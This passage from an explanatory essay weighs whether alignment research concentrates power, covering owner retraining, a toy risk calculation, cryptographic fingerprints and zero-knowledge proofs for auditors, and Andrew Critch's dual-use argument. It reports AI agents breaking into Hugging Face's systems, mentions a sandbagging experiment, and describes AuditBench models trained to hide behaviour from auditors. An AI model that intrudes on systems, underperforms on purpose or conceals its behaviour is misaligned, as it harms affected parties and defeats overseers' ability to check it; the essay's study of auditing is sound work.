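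Unlike customers of a hosted model, owners of a local one can retrain it to fix a fault. The sandbagging experiment suggests that this sometimes works even when the owner can't find the fault. But retraining would take skills that most people don't have, as using PGP did in 1999.

### Replies to the comparison

#### A danger that rulers and citizens share

The comparison with encryption leaves out the danger that an AI system will pursue something nobody asked for. A weak cipher hurts one side and helps the other, but an uncontrollable AI system could hurt both. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face wanted OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. Alignment research that prevents such incidents therefore benefits people with little power as well as those with a lot, and cryptography has no real equivalent.

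This is a strong reply, but how strong depends on how much the same research encourages abuse. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that without further alignment research there is a 20 per cent chance that people lose control of advanced AI. In the other 80 per cent of cases, somebody keeps control, and one time in ten they use it to dominate everyone else. The total chance of a bad outcome is then 20 + 8 = 28 per cent.

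Now suppose research halves the chance of losing control, to 10 per cent. If controllers still abuse their position one time in ten, the total falls to 10 + 9 = 19 per cent. If greater obedience tempts or enables them to abuse it one time in four, the total rises to 10 + 22.5 = 32.5 per cent. At one time in five, the total stays at 28 per cent, the same as before the research.

Nobody knows the real numbers, and the calculation treats the two disasters as equally bad, which many people would dispute. Someone who expects loss of control to kill everyone would accept much more tyranny to avoid it. But the calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. It also shows that steps to prevent abuse, such as stronger courts or better audits, make alignment research more valuable.

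#### Assistants that serve individuals

Obedience can also help people who aren't in charge of anything. A reliable assistant could explain a tenant's rights or draft an appeal against a benefits decision. It could also manage encryption keys, which might have helped most of the participants in Whitten and Tygar's study.

Obedient AI systems can help overseers too. The AI agent in *AuditBench* followed its instructions and ran more audits than any group of humans would have had the patience for. But current agents aren't very reliable at this work. Outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, complained that the results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones.

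Whether this shifts power depends on who else has an assistant. If a tenant and a landlord both get one, the tenant probably gains more, since the landlord could already afford a lawyer. But a government can run a million copies, and a citizen's hosted assistant still follows the hosting company's instructions before the citizen's.

#### Cryptographic proofs for overseers

Cryptography might give the person checking a model some of the advantage they lack. A developer could publish a kind of fingerprint of its model or its hidden instructions, which would commit the developer to them without revealing them. To use the small numbers from the Diffie-Hellman example, suppose the number 6 represents a chatbot's hidden instructions. In January the company publishes 5⁶ mod 23 = 8. In March a court orders it to show its January instructions to an auditor. If the company produces a different set,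 represented by 7, the auditor calculates 5⁷ mod 23 = 17, which doesn't match the published 8, and knows the company has switched them. Real systems use much larger numbers and other methods, so that nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint or find a second set of instructions that matches it.

A zero-knowledge proof could also show that a particular answer came from the model with that fingerprint, while keeping the parameters secret. This would prevent a company from showing auditors one model and giving customers another. These proofs still take a lot of computation. zkLLM, a system published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

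Apple uses a method that takes less computation for some of its AI features. For these features, an iPhone sends data only to servers that can show they are running software whose fingerprint Apple has published in a public log. Researchers can inspect that software, but they still have to trust Apple's hardware.

These methods would let an overseer check with mathematical confidence which model a company was running. They wouldn't show whether the model was biased, because the fingerprint of a biased model is as valid as any other. The auditor would still have to find the bias, and would face the same difficulties as in the experiments. The company would also have to agree to publish a fingerprint, or a government would have to require it.

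#### Does it matter who uses the research?

AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that whether technical work on AI safety or alignment is good always depends on who applies it. A user can ask an obedient model to help build an unsafe one. Tools that explain a model's internals also help developers improve it faster. Like the people who want alignment methods kept private, Critch thinks that better alignment tends to speed up AI development, though he doesn't think this is always bad. He wants researchers to think about who will receive their work and what those people will do with it, but he isn't asking them to stop.

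Someone who thinks loss of control is by far the greater danger can answer that work on obedience helps on average, even if the researcher doesn't know who will use it. This makes Critch's warning less urgent but doesn't refute it, since he claims only that such work can do harm.

Others suggest exceptions, such as public demonstrations that a model's safeguards are easy to remove. These can alert people to a danger that companies would rather not discuss. But a company that kept the same findings secret could use them to remove a competitor's safeguards, so their value depends partly on who learns of them, which supports Critch's point.

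*AuditBench* is an example of the choice he describes. To test ways of finding hidden behaviour, the researchers first had to learn how to hide it well, and they released the models, training data and code. A developer that wanted to deceive its users might learn something from them. Auditors probably gain more, because a large developer could already have worked out how to train a model to hide its behaviour, while few outsiders had 56 such models to practise on.
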